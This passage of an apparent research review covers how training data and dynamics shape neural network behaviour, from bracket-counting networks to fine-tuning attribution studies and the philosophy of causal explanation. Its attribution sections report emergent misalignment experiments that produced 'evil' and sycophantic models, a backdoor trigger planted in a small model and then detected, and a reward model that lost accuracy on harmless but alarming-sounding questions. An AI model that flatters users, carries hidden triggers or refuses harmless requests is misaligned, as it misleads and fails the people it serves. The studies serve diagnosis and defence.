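They concluded that the jump comes from three parts that develop together: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label. Most earlier work had treated copying as easy and focused on the other two.

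Measurements on ordinary checkpoints would not have separated these parts. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run, supplied perfect matching to each and recorded the loss. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly. In a normal run, copying develops slowly while matching is poor, because copying the wrong label does little to reduce the loss. Supplying perfect matching afterwards can't add the training updates that would have developed copying earlier.

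Clamping also helped explain the effects of data. Using more image classes or more labels delayed the jump. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Retraining on different data without clamping would have shown only that both changes cause a delay.

Singh and colleagues first tried giving the network a finished first layer from another run. The network learned much faster if that run had the same starting parameters as its own than if it had different ones. Runs with different starting parameters store the same information in different directions, so Singh and colleagues fixed the activations instead of the weights. To use this method, a researcher has to know the ideal output of each part, which is possible for a small artificial task but difficult for most behaviour in a large language model.

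The bracket task is simple enough to test a proposed origin by retraining. Li and colleagues linked nesting to attention heads that mark a negative running balance. One could train networks in set-ups where they normally learn to count, but give them the signal from these heads at the start. If the networks then learned to check nesting, the difficulty of forming such heads would be part of the reason they normally count. If they still counted, the obstacle would have to lie elsewhere, for example in how the later layers use the signal.

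## Tracing behaviours acquired in fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it answer questions like an assistant. Fine-tuning is often short enough for researchers to repeat in full. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on 64,000 examples in 500 updates, whereas pretraining a Pythia model takes 143,000 updates. The model before fine-tuning also provides a baseline, since a behaviour it already shows can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

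Behaviours acquired in fine-tuning are difficult to trace because a fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a bracket network could already count brackets and check nesting before fine-tuning. A few fine-tuning strings might be enough to make it rely on counting. Those strings would explain why the network relies on counting, but not how it learned to count.

### Taught or brought out

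Rosser and Lee seem to have run into this problem in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, its developers added a "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens, focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

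One experiment took each behaviour in turn, removed the 10% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest for it, and retrained the model. Refusal was the only behaviour for which this worked clearly better than removing a random 10%. Removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling".

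Fine-tuning on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal. The model began to refuse again when Rosser and Lee added back the examples most associated with refusal. Refusal therefore depended on particular fine-tuning examples, unlike most of the other behaviours.

Their best guess is that mid-training had already taught the model several assistant-like characters, and that almost any assistant data brings these out. The fine-tuning data may also teach the behaviours through weak cues spread over thousands of examples. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from the checkpoint before mid-training, especially for validating feelings, which gives some support to the first explanation. But the mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning, so part of what looks like new behaviour may just be the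 model staying on the question more often.

### A direction in place of a test answer

A standard influence function attributes the loss on a particular answer to training examples, but an answer contains much besides the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

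They replace the loss with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as the weights of a probe that detects it. If a(x) is the activation vector at one layer for input x, the quantity to explain is

f_v(x) = v · a(x).

For an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), this is 2.6. Putting f_v into the classical formula gives the influence of a training example z, leaving out a constant factor:

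−∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

(The paper's version omits the minus sign.) The score still depends on a test input x, because the gradient of f_v does. For x, Kowal and colleagues used the answers in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most strongly.

They also derive two scores that take less compute by dropping the Hessian and the gradients. "Projection difference" measures how much further the training response lies along v than the response the model would have given. "Vector filter" leaves out the model's own response and computes v · a(z), so it measures how much an example resembles the trait rather than the effect of training on it.

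| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Standard influence function | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures leave out the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian.

The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or mistakes in arithmetic. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

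Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four data sets and both traits. The scores that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the test, as with medical advice and "evil", but vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on two of the data sets.

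A probe also beat EK-FAC in the similar experiment by Rosser and Lee described earlier. Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest cut misaligned answers to 2.7%, compared with 12.2% for EK-FAC.

The advantage was smaller on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector filter gave the best result. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest still scored 67 on instructions, and 0.8 on "evil". The small amount of data needed suggests that the model had much of its ability to follow instructions before fine-tuning.

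A score based on v can show which examples push a model along a direction, but not how the direction formed. The researcher must also choose a trait first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid choosing one in a model with 33 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they looked for the internal features that changed most during fine-tuning and scored examples by their influence on those features. This ranking found the responsible examples with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. The result is promising, but a planted trigger is much more distinct than most heuristics.

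### The same examples deleted, reweighted and rewritten

Removing high-scoring examples worked in those tests because half of each data set was bad. Luo and colleagues studied an ordinary fine-tuning mixture, in which the relevant examples are scarcer and less obvious. They traced the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the 64,000 examples by their effect on the log-probability of declining 300 such questions, then took 1,600 from each end. The "helpful" examples should strengthen the behaviour and the "harmful" ones should weaken it.

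One "helpful" example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined. One "harmful" example asked whether two musical works were similar, and the response confidently compared them.

They retrained four models after deleting each group, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with short refusals to answer. In further runs, the replacement responses complied with the request instead. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

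| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten to decline | "Helpful" examples rewritten to decline | "Harmful" examples rewritten to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the selected examples raised the share by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with at most 5.5 for random examples. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had unstable effects during training, and neither more examples nor a larger weight produced the predicted changes.

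The effect of rewriting also changed during training. With "helpful" examples it was often large early and faded later, while with "harmful" examples it tended to build up and was still growing late in the run. Gemma3-4B was an exception. Either group could therefore have ranked higher in a comparison at a single checkpoint.

The models did not simply learn to refuse everything. For OLMo2-7B with rewritten "harmful" examples, the share of its refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%, but its overall accuracy at deciding when to answer stayed at 70%. The gains were also largest on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores.

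Safety refusals in OLMo2-7B showed a similar contrast. The model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 84%. Rewriting the "helpful" examples so that their responses complied lowered it to 42%, and rewriting random examples lowered it to 63%. Deleting the "helpful" examples lowered it only to 82.5%, while deleting random ones lowered it to 80.6%. On a test with disguised harmful requests, though, rewriting "helpful" examples had almost the same effect as rewriting random ones, so most of the effect there came from the new responses rather than the choice of examples.

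These results weaken the case for treating a high score as evidence that an example caused the behaviour. Rewriting a response adds a lesson that was never in the original data, so its success shows that the example is a good place to teach the behaviour, not that the original response taught it. In three of the four models, the best examples to rewrite came from the end of the ranking whose examples were supposed to weaken the behaviour.

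The scores still contain useful information. Many of the selected examples concerned unanswerable questions, and selecting examples with a ranking computed on OLMo2-1B usually worked better for the other models than selecting them at random. Similar examples among the remaining 62,400 may also have masked the effect of deletion.

### Reweighting a reward model's training data

Changing the weight of training data can work when the weights cover the whole data set. Wang and colleagues did this with patterning in the reward model described earlier, which preferred long, heavily formatted answers. The training data contained 74,508 pairs of responses, and each pair j received the weight

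ρⱼ = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ,

where χ holds the susceptibilities of the benchmark losses to each pair. The target dμ was (2, −1, −2) for the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench, and the strength α was 250. Wang and colleagues chose both after trying several settings.

The resulting 14-point gain on Hard was uneven. Accuracy rose from 30% to 66% on chat questions and from 21% to 35% on mathematics, but stayed at 29% on code. The weights correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the difference in length between the two responses. Weights based on length alone worked far worse, so the relevant property of the data involves more than whether the longer response won.

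About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which Wang and colleagues implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping them reverses the preference the model learns from each pair. This is closer to rewriting the data than to reweighting it, so the gain can't be credited to reweighting alone.

Wang and colleagues' most careful tracing concerns a side effect, a loss of accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming. RM-Bench includes such questions, for example how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. On the Easy version of these, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, because discouraging length would reduce the weight of those pairs. They found 2,112 pairs in which the preferred answer was at least twice as long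 as the rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall.

They then set those weights back to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The drop shrank from 44 points to 13, while the gain on Hard remained. This is good evidence that the low weights caused most of the side effect. But the result explains only a fault that the reweighting introduced, not how the original model came to prefer long answers.

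The study's success is weaker evidence for singular learning theory than it might seem. The equation behind the weights holds for small changes, but the requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues say that the method's usefulness for changes this large is an empirical finding and does not follow from the theory. They used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted their second benchmark when choosing the settings.

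### Learning from rewards

Developers often use a reward model for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The data change as the model does, rather than coming from a fixed set of labelled examples. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*.

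They replace the loss with regret G(w), the gap between the best possible average reward and the average reward of the policy with parameters w. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) After n recorded episodes, the weight of w is proportional to

φ(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w)),

where Gₙ is an estimate of regret from those episodes. Earlier versions of the policy produced some of them, so the estimate counts each episode in proportion to how likely it is under w. If w is twice as likely to produce an episode as the policy that did produce it, that episode counts double. Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy is then approximately

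F ≈ n Gₙ + λ log n.

The trade-off is the same as before, with regret in place of loss.

They tested this in a grid where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. Going to the corner is a heuristic, like counting brackets, because it often succeeds without using the cheese's location. The table gives estimates of λ averaged over 25 runs.

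| Phase | What the mouse did | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Went to the corner, through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose, as predicted. The formula also gives a rough estimate of when a switch should happen. If phases 2 and 3 differed by 0.01 in regret, a gap of about 200 in λ would put the switch near 250,000 episodes.

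The choice of episodes affected which heuristics appeared. When the cheese was at a random location in 70% of episodes and slow routes carried little penalty, the policy skipped phase 2. Earlier work had shown that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Always putting the cheese in the corner corresponds to leaving `))((` out of the bracket data.

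The experiment shows that λ and regret move together in training, but it doesn't show that the posterior makes the same switches. Elliott and colleagues leave open how changes in training relate to changes in the posterior, and Levine calls this question central for singular learning theory. The theorem also needs an extra condition at policies that are stable but not optimal, and a heuristic like going to the corner would be one of these. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could compute regret exactly, which nobody can do for a chatbot. They suggest that reward models learn "longer is better" for the same reason, but they did not test this.

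### Limits of access and cost

All the language models in these studies have public parameters, and the researchers had the fine-tuning data. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the checkpoints for the largest commercial models, so they can't score the fine-tuning examples or tell whether a behaviour was already there before fine-tuning.

Computing time is a problem even with full access. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring a million examples would take about two weeks with Concept Influence and about 16 hours with vector filter. Computing the susceptibilities for the reward model took Wang and colleagues about 2,000 hours of GPU time on B200s, among the fastest AI chips, and every new target required another training run. Rosser and Lee had to limit themselves to a 1% sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, and they trained a small set of added parameters instead of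 the whole model. Even so, retraining took more computation than any other step.

Tracing a behaviour to training before fine-tuning takes far more computation. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included a collection that its developers later reused for fine-tuning, so a full test would have to change both stages. Training 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 3,000 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. Comparing 50 altered runs with 50 ordinary ones would take about 300,000 H100 hours, for a model much smaller than the leading ones.

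Computing scores on a small model and using them on a larger one saves some computation. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on Hard by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design and pretraining. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open model on data they suspect a company used. If the behaviour appears, the data can produce it in that model, but the company's model may have acquired it another way.

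## What a training history explains and what it leaves out

With unlimited computing time, researchers could establish exactly which training strings and updates led a bracket network to count. They still might not know how it counts, which is a separate question from how it learned to. Biologists have distinguished between these two kinds of question for decades.

### How a behaviour works and how it came about

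In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes from ultimate ones. A warbler flies south on a particular night because shorter days and a cold front trigger the flight, which is the proximate cause. Its species migrates at all because birds that stayed would starve in winter, which is the ultimate cause. Two years later Niko Tinbergen divided the study of animal behaviour into four questions: what mechanism produces the behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for, and how it evolved.

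*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates these questions for AI systems and places training data, settings and architecture under the question of development. For a bracket network, the mechanism is the computation that turns a string into a label, and the development is the training run.

Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability research neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds, by which they mean training. That label would be wrong in biology. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) gives the usual classification, in which development and mechanism are both proximate causes. Training resembles development because it happens to one individual, but it also resembles evolution because it favours whatever lowers the loss, so "mechanism" and "history" are safer terms than "proximate" and "ultimate".

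A researcher can know what in training produced a heuristic without knowing how the network carries it out, or the reverse. When Wang and Murfet added almost nested strings to the training set, all 100 networks trained on it learned to count. Someone who read only that result would know how to make networks count without having examined any attention heads.

For the opposite case, we can write a counting network by hand. One attention head attends equally to every bracket, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Its output is

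(o(n) − c(n)) / n,

which is 0 for `))((` and 0.5 for `((()`. A last step accepts the string if the output is 0. We know everything about how this network works, and it has no training history at all.

### The case for studying the history

Biderman and colleagues accept that it can be useful to know why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, for instance when a company has to vouch for a product. But that explanation covers only one set of parameters, while an account of how training produces a behaviour would cover every model the same process could produce.

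Researchers have proposed three abilities as signs of progress in explaining how training produces a model's properties. The first is predicting a property before training ends, ideally before it starts. The second is intervening when a run is heading toward an undesirable result. The third and hardest is designing a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance. Prediction already works for the loss, which engineers forecast from smaller runs. Design mostly doesn't work. For example, nobody knows what share of women the training images should contain for an image generator to match the real share of women in a given profession. Using the real share in the training images isn't enough.

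By this standard, the bracket task is half solved. Wang and Murfet can reliably produce networks that count brackets, but many networks trained on their set for nesting still counted. They can't yet design a network that checks nesting unless they show it strings like `))((`.

Biderman and colleagues consider these abilities necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict without explaining. They also answer four opposing views. One, held by some engineers, is that experiments and patches are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues reply that methods found by trial at one scale give little guidance at the next. Another view is that networks are too complex or too random for theory. They respond that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to describe random processes well.

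Another group expects AI systems to do the research, whether or not people can follow it. Biderman and colleagues object that this would produce better models whose failures remain just as mysterious. The objection holds against the view that nobody needs to follow the research, but an automated researcher could also produce explanations that people understand. Finally, many people who work on safety argue that deployed systems need fixes now. Biderman and colleagues agree, but argue that the habit of patching is why failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) keep recurring.

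This last reply criticises suppressing a behaviour without asking why it developed. Barez and colleagues say it is a mistake to read this as hostility to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is itself a training process with its own history.

### The case for studying the finished model

The most direct objection to studying history isn't among those four. It is that the finished model already contains everything that determines its behaviour. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, once the input and any intervention are fixed, a network's activations and output are deterministic. (Chatbots usually pick words at random, but the parameters and the input fix the probabilities.) In symbols,

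p(output | input, w, history) = p(output | input, w).

Two networks with the same design and parameters behave identically, even if they were trained differently. If we had a complete account of how a network works now, knowing its training history could not improve our predictions of its behavior.

The equation is correct, but having w is not the same as explaining it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one could write a whole language model as a single enormous function, but that this would be useless as an explanation. No one can try every input either, since even the bracket task has about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols. The training history narrows the search to inputs that were missing from training.

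Explaining a network requires simplifying it, and there may be several ways to do so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are unique and recommends either stricter criteria or an explicit statement of what an explanation is for. Training history allows one easy check, which is to apply the same interpretation method to the network before training. If the result is just as convincing, the interpretation is poor evidence of what the network learned. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, and maps of the input features that matter most, gave plausible interpretations of networks with random, untrained parameters.

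A training history can also explain parts of a model that have no present use. The one-layer networks that followed First-Symbol on the disagreement strings did not follow it on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is a circuit left over from early training, which these networks had learned to suppress only on ordinary strings. Two facts support this. Other one-layer networks often passed through a stage with the same score before they settled on counting, and this behavior appeared only without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits. An analysis of the final parameters could find such a circuit but would not explain why the network has a circuit it doesn't need.

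The same reasoning doesn't cover every odd component. The heads that made networks worse at rejecting strings like `))((` were more common in networks trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues doubt that these heads are leftovers. They suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

### What makes a cause explanatory

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation applies equally well to mechanisms and histories. It belongs to a family of theories that treat causes as handles for changing their effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. Roughly, X causes Y if some way of changing X would change Y, and affects Y only through X. Weight decay is a cause of counting in one-layer networks because, with everything else the same, networks trained without it often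 learn First-Symbol instead.

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) calls this one of the two dominant accounts of scientific explanation and gives invariance as its test for a causal generalization, meaning that the generalization must continue to hold under at least some interventions. It does not have to be a law of nature, a point Woodward makes about biology in *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001). This matters for neural networks too, because few claims about training hold without exception.

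Some causes also explain an outcome better than others. A stable cause keeps its effect when background conditions, such as the seed, change. A specific cause is like a dimmer, whose different settings give different results, while an unspecific one is like a fuse, which only has to be intact. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, applies this to biological development, where one protein can trigger the formation of a whole body part. The protein permits the process but doesn't determine the details. In the bracket task, a working optimizer is like the fuse, and the mix of strings is more like the dimmer, since Wang and Murfet's two modified sets pushed networks in opposite directions.

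### When no single example matters

Redundant training examples can hide a cause. If a network learns to count whenever its training data includes at least 100 of 10,000 almost nested strings, it will still learn to count after any 9,900 of them are removed. Testing the strings one at a time would therefore identify none of them as a cause.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) analyses this problem for the components of a model, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so neither seems to be the cause.

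In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Something similar probably happens often in training. The network learns to count from early strings, so later strings of the same kind produce small gradients and change it little. If a researcher removes the early strings, the network learns to count from the later ones instead.

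Woodward's account handles this well if we intervene on a different variable, the number of almost nested strings. That number is a cause even if no single string is, because lowering it from 10,000 to 50 changes the outcome. So it is unsurprising that induction heads still formed with 95% of the data masked. Mueller recommends adding suspected causes where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. In training, that means adding almost nested strings to a set that has none.

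He concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up instead of being fully redundant, so each has a small, measurable effect. That is another reason to use a continuous measure.

But the researcher still has to find the right group. Twenty candidate groups of strings have over a million possible combinations, so nobody can test them all, and a search that adds one group at a time can miss groups that matter only together. There may also be no good way to assign credit to a single string. In the example, removing a string makes a difference only if exactly 9,900 others are already gone, and the choice of those 9,900 is arbitrary.

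### Causes that hold in one run

Some causes of a model's heuristics depend on the random seed. The blocks of text that mattered most for arithmetic in one training run were mostly not the ones that mattered in another run with a different seed. Such a cause may still help explain the run in which it occurred.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof as an example of a system in which tiny differences have large effects. If someone nudges the ball and it rolls left, the nudge caused it to go left. But the nudge is an unstable cause, because it would not have changed the direction of a ball that was already a few centimetres down the right-hand side. The slope of the roof is a much more stable cause, but it only explains why the ball rolls down at all.

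A claim about one training run can also be true, and a researcher, unlike a historian, can test it by rerunning the events. Such a claim may be just what someone needs to explain a particular network's failure.

A full explanation of one training run is of little use to someone about to train the next network, and it might be a long list of accidents, such as which strings shared a batch at step 312. It is sensible to report how often a result holds across runs, for example that removing a group of strings kept the network from learning to count in 41 of 50 runs, and to say whether the seeds, the data order or both varied.

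### Effects that pass through other components

Training data often affect one component through another, as with the two heads of the induction circuit. Tracing such effects link by link can go wrong, as Mueller explains with an example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have survived without it.

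A training run can have the same structure. Suppose an early batch pushes a bracket network towards First-Symbol, later updates correct this, and the network ends up counting. The early batch caused the correction, and without the correction the network would not count. But if the early batch had been left out, the network would have counted anyway, because there would have been nothing to correct.

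One remedy is to measure the whole effect directly, then measure how much of it goes through the component in between. Suppose removing a class of strings lowers the margin in favour of accepting `))((` by 0.6, but only by 0.2 when the researcher clamps an early head to its normal output throughout training. If the effects are additive, 0.4 of the 0.6 drop goes through the head. Researchers can safely combine links in some cases, such as when every path from the cause to the effect goes through the component in between and the cause can put that component into any of its possible states.

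Mueller doubts that single neurons or heads often meet this condition, because too many paths bypass them. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each create a million paths between a neuron before them and one after them. He therefore advises treating each link as a local fact, while still studying links that barely affect the final output.

Mueller's own example is a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found a component that promotes the next number, but no inputs to that component, because it kept only parts with a clear effect on the final prediction. Mueller repeated the search with the component's own activity as the target and found features earlier in the model that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The same search also turned up features for citations, which may reflect the test data more than the mechanism.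 Similarly, someone tracing training data can score examples by their effect on the final behaviour and miss the preparatory steps, or score them for each step and end up with far more causes than anyone can interpret.

### Rather than what?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, treats why-questions as contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. In the bracket study, the answer depends on which alternative is meant.

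| Network that counts | Compared with | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A network that learned no pattern at all | Labels that counting predicts |
| One layer | A one-layer network that follows First-Symbol | Usually weight decay |
| One layer | A deeper network close to Nested | Depth |
| Three layers | A network with the same settings, close to Nested | The starting parameters or the data order |

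Only the first answer is about what the training data contained. Two researchers could therefore disagree about the origin of counting just because they are thinking of different rows of this table.

Even though people choose which question to ask, the answer is a matter of fact. Once someone asks about First-Symbol, for example, an experiment can settle whether weight decay made the difference.

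A harder problem is that researchers may not have the model they need for the comparison. Li and colleagues had networks of every kind in the table, but for most heuristics in a chatbot, nobody has a second model that learned the proper rule from the same data. Sometimes nobody can say what the proper rule would be. Researchers can then test only the contrast between having the heuristic and having none, which is usually less interesting than the contrast with the proper rule.

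### How much detail to include

A good causal explanation includes what makes a difference to the effect and leaves out what doesn't. To explain why a bracket network counts, it is more helpful to say that the training set had no strings like `))((` than to list the network's starting parameters and all 200,000 training strings in order, or to say only that training favoured counting.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account can't determine how detailed an explanation should be. In her view, its criteria lead to explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty. If she is right, something outside the theory has to set the level of detail.

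In practice, stability can largely determine the right level of explanation. Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 is at the wrong level if other neurons do the same job at the next checkpoint, and that the right level is one at which the claim continues to hold. This rule is reasonable for general theories, but it depends on the range of conditions someone cares about. For an engineer who wants to repair one fixed model, neuron 347 may be the right level.

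### Can there be general explanations of training?

Stein and Raidl doubt that researchers can fully understand how networks learn, even with complete access to the training process. They compare training to natural systems such as ecosystems. Training is sensitive to the initial parameters, the data and the order of the data. It also contains feedback, because each update changes the parameters that determine the next gradient. In one experiment they cite, changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

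Unlike weather forecasters, researchers who train networks know the exact equations and the exact starting state. Stein and Raidl argue that they still cannot predict even roughly what a change will do without running it.

Sensitivity to data might also prevent unifying explanations, which cover many cases with one generalization or pattern of argument. If every data set leads to its own kind of behaviour, each may need its own explanation. Stein and Raidl leave this question open. They know of many studies that test whether a model's performance holds up when the data change, but none that test whether an explanation of the training process does.

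The bracket networks provide a small test of whether an explanation holds when starting parameters and data order change. The generalization "one-layer networks don't learn to check nesting" held for all 90 of them. Li and colleagues may have found the reason, since no network of any depth had a head in its first layer that tracked where the running balance was negative. But "weight decay favours counting" held for networks with one and three layers and not for those with two. So an unpredictable outcome may or may not have a stable explanation. All of these networks learned from the same kind of strings, so the test doesn't cover changes in the data distribution.

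Stein and Raidl may understate their own case in one respect. They think the method for choosing the starting parameters matters more than the exact values, but some bracket networks reached different solutions when only the exact values differed.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They agree that the obstacle is complexity rather than access, since researchers can record every parameter and gradient. But they expect to find simple regularities beneath the complexity by describing averages instead of individual parameters, as physicists did with gases. Some regularities already have practical uses. For example, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one. Very different systems also seem to learn alike. Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same data,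 produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems behave the same way, the explanation should lie in what they have in common.

These successes mostly concern overall performance and typical behaviour, whereas a heuristic becomes visible on unusual inputs. A theory could predict the loss of all 270 networks without identifying which ones learned to count. Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not try to describe everything, and they list as an open question the one that matters most for heuristics, whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense.

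They want such a theory to explain why mechanisms form, as evolution does for the parts of an organism. This requires a definition of a mechanism, and they note that the field doesn't share one. They refer to causal abstraction, a framing that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes the idea as using a causal model that faithfully simplifies the real one.

For the hand-written counting network, the simpler model computes the balance, then accepts the string if the balance is zero. To test it, we run the network on `(())` but replace the head's output with the 0.5 it gives for `((()`. The simpler model predicts that the network will now reject `(())`, and it does. If the simpler model correctly predicts the result of such swaps for every pair of strings, it is faithful to the network.

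A causal model of training could be tested in a similar way. Its variables might be depth, weight decay and the mix of strings, and it might predict the share of runs that produce a network that counts. It would be faithful if changing each variable in real training runs changed that share as predicted. Such a model would not explain why a particular seed led to counting. It could still be enough for a developer choosing a training set, but not for someone who has to explain a single finished network.
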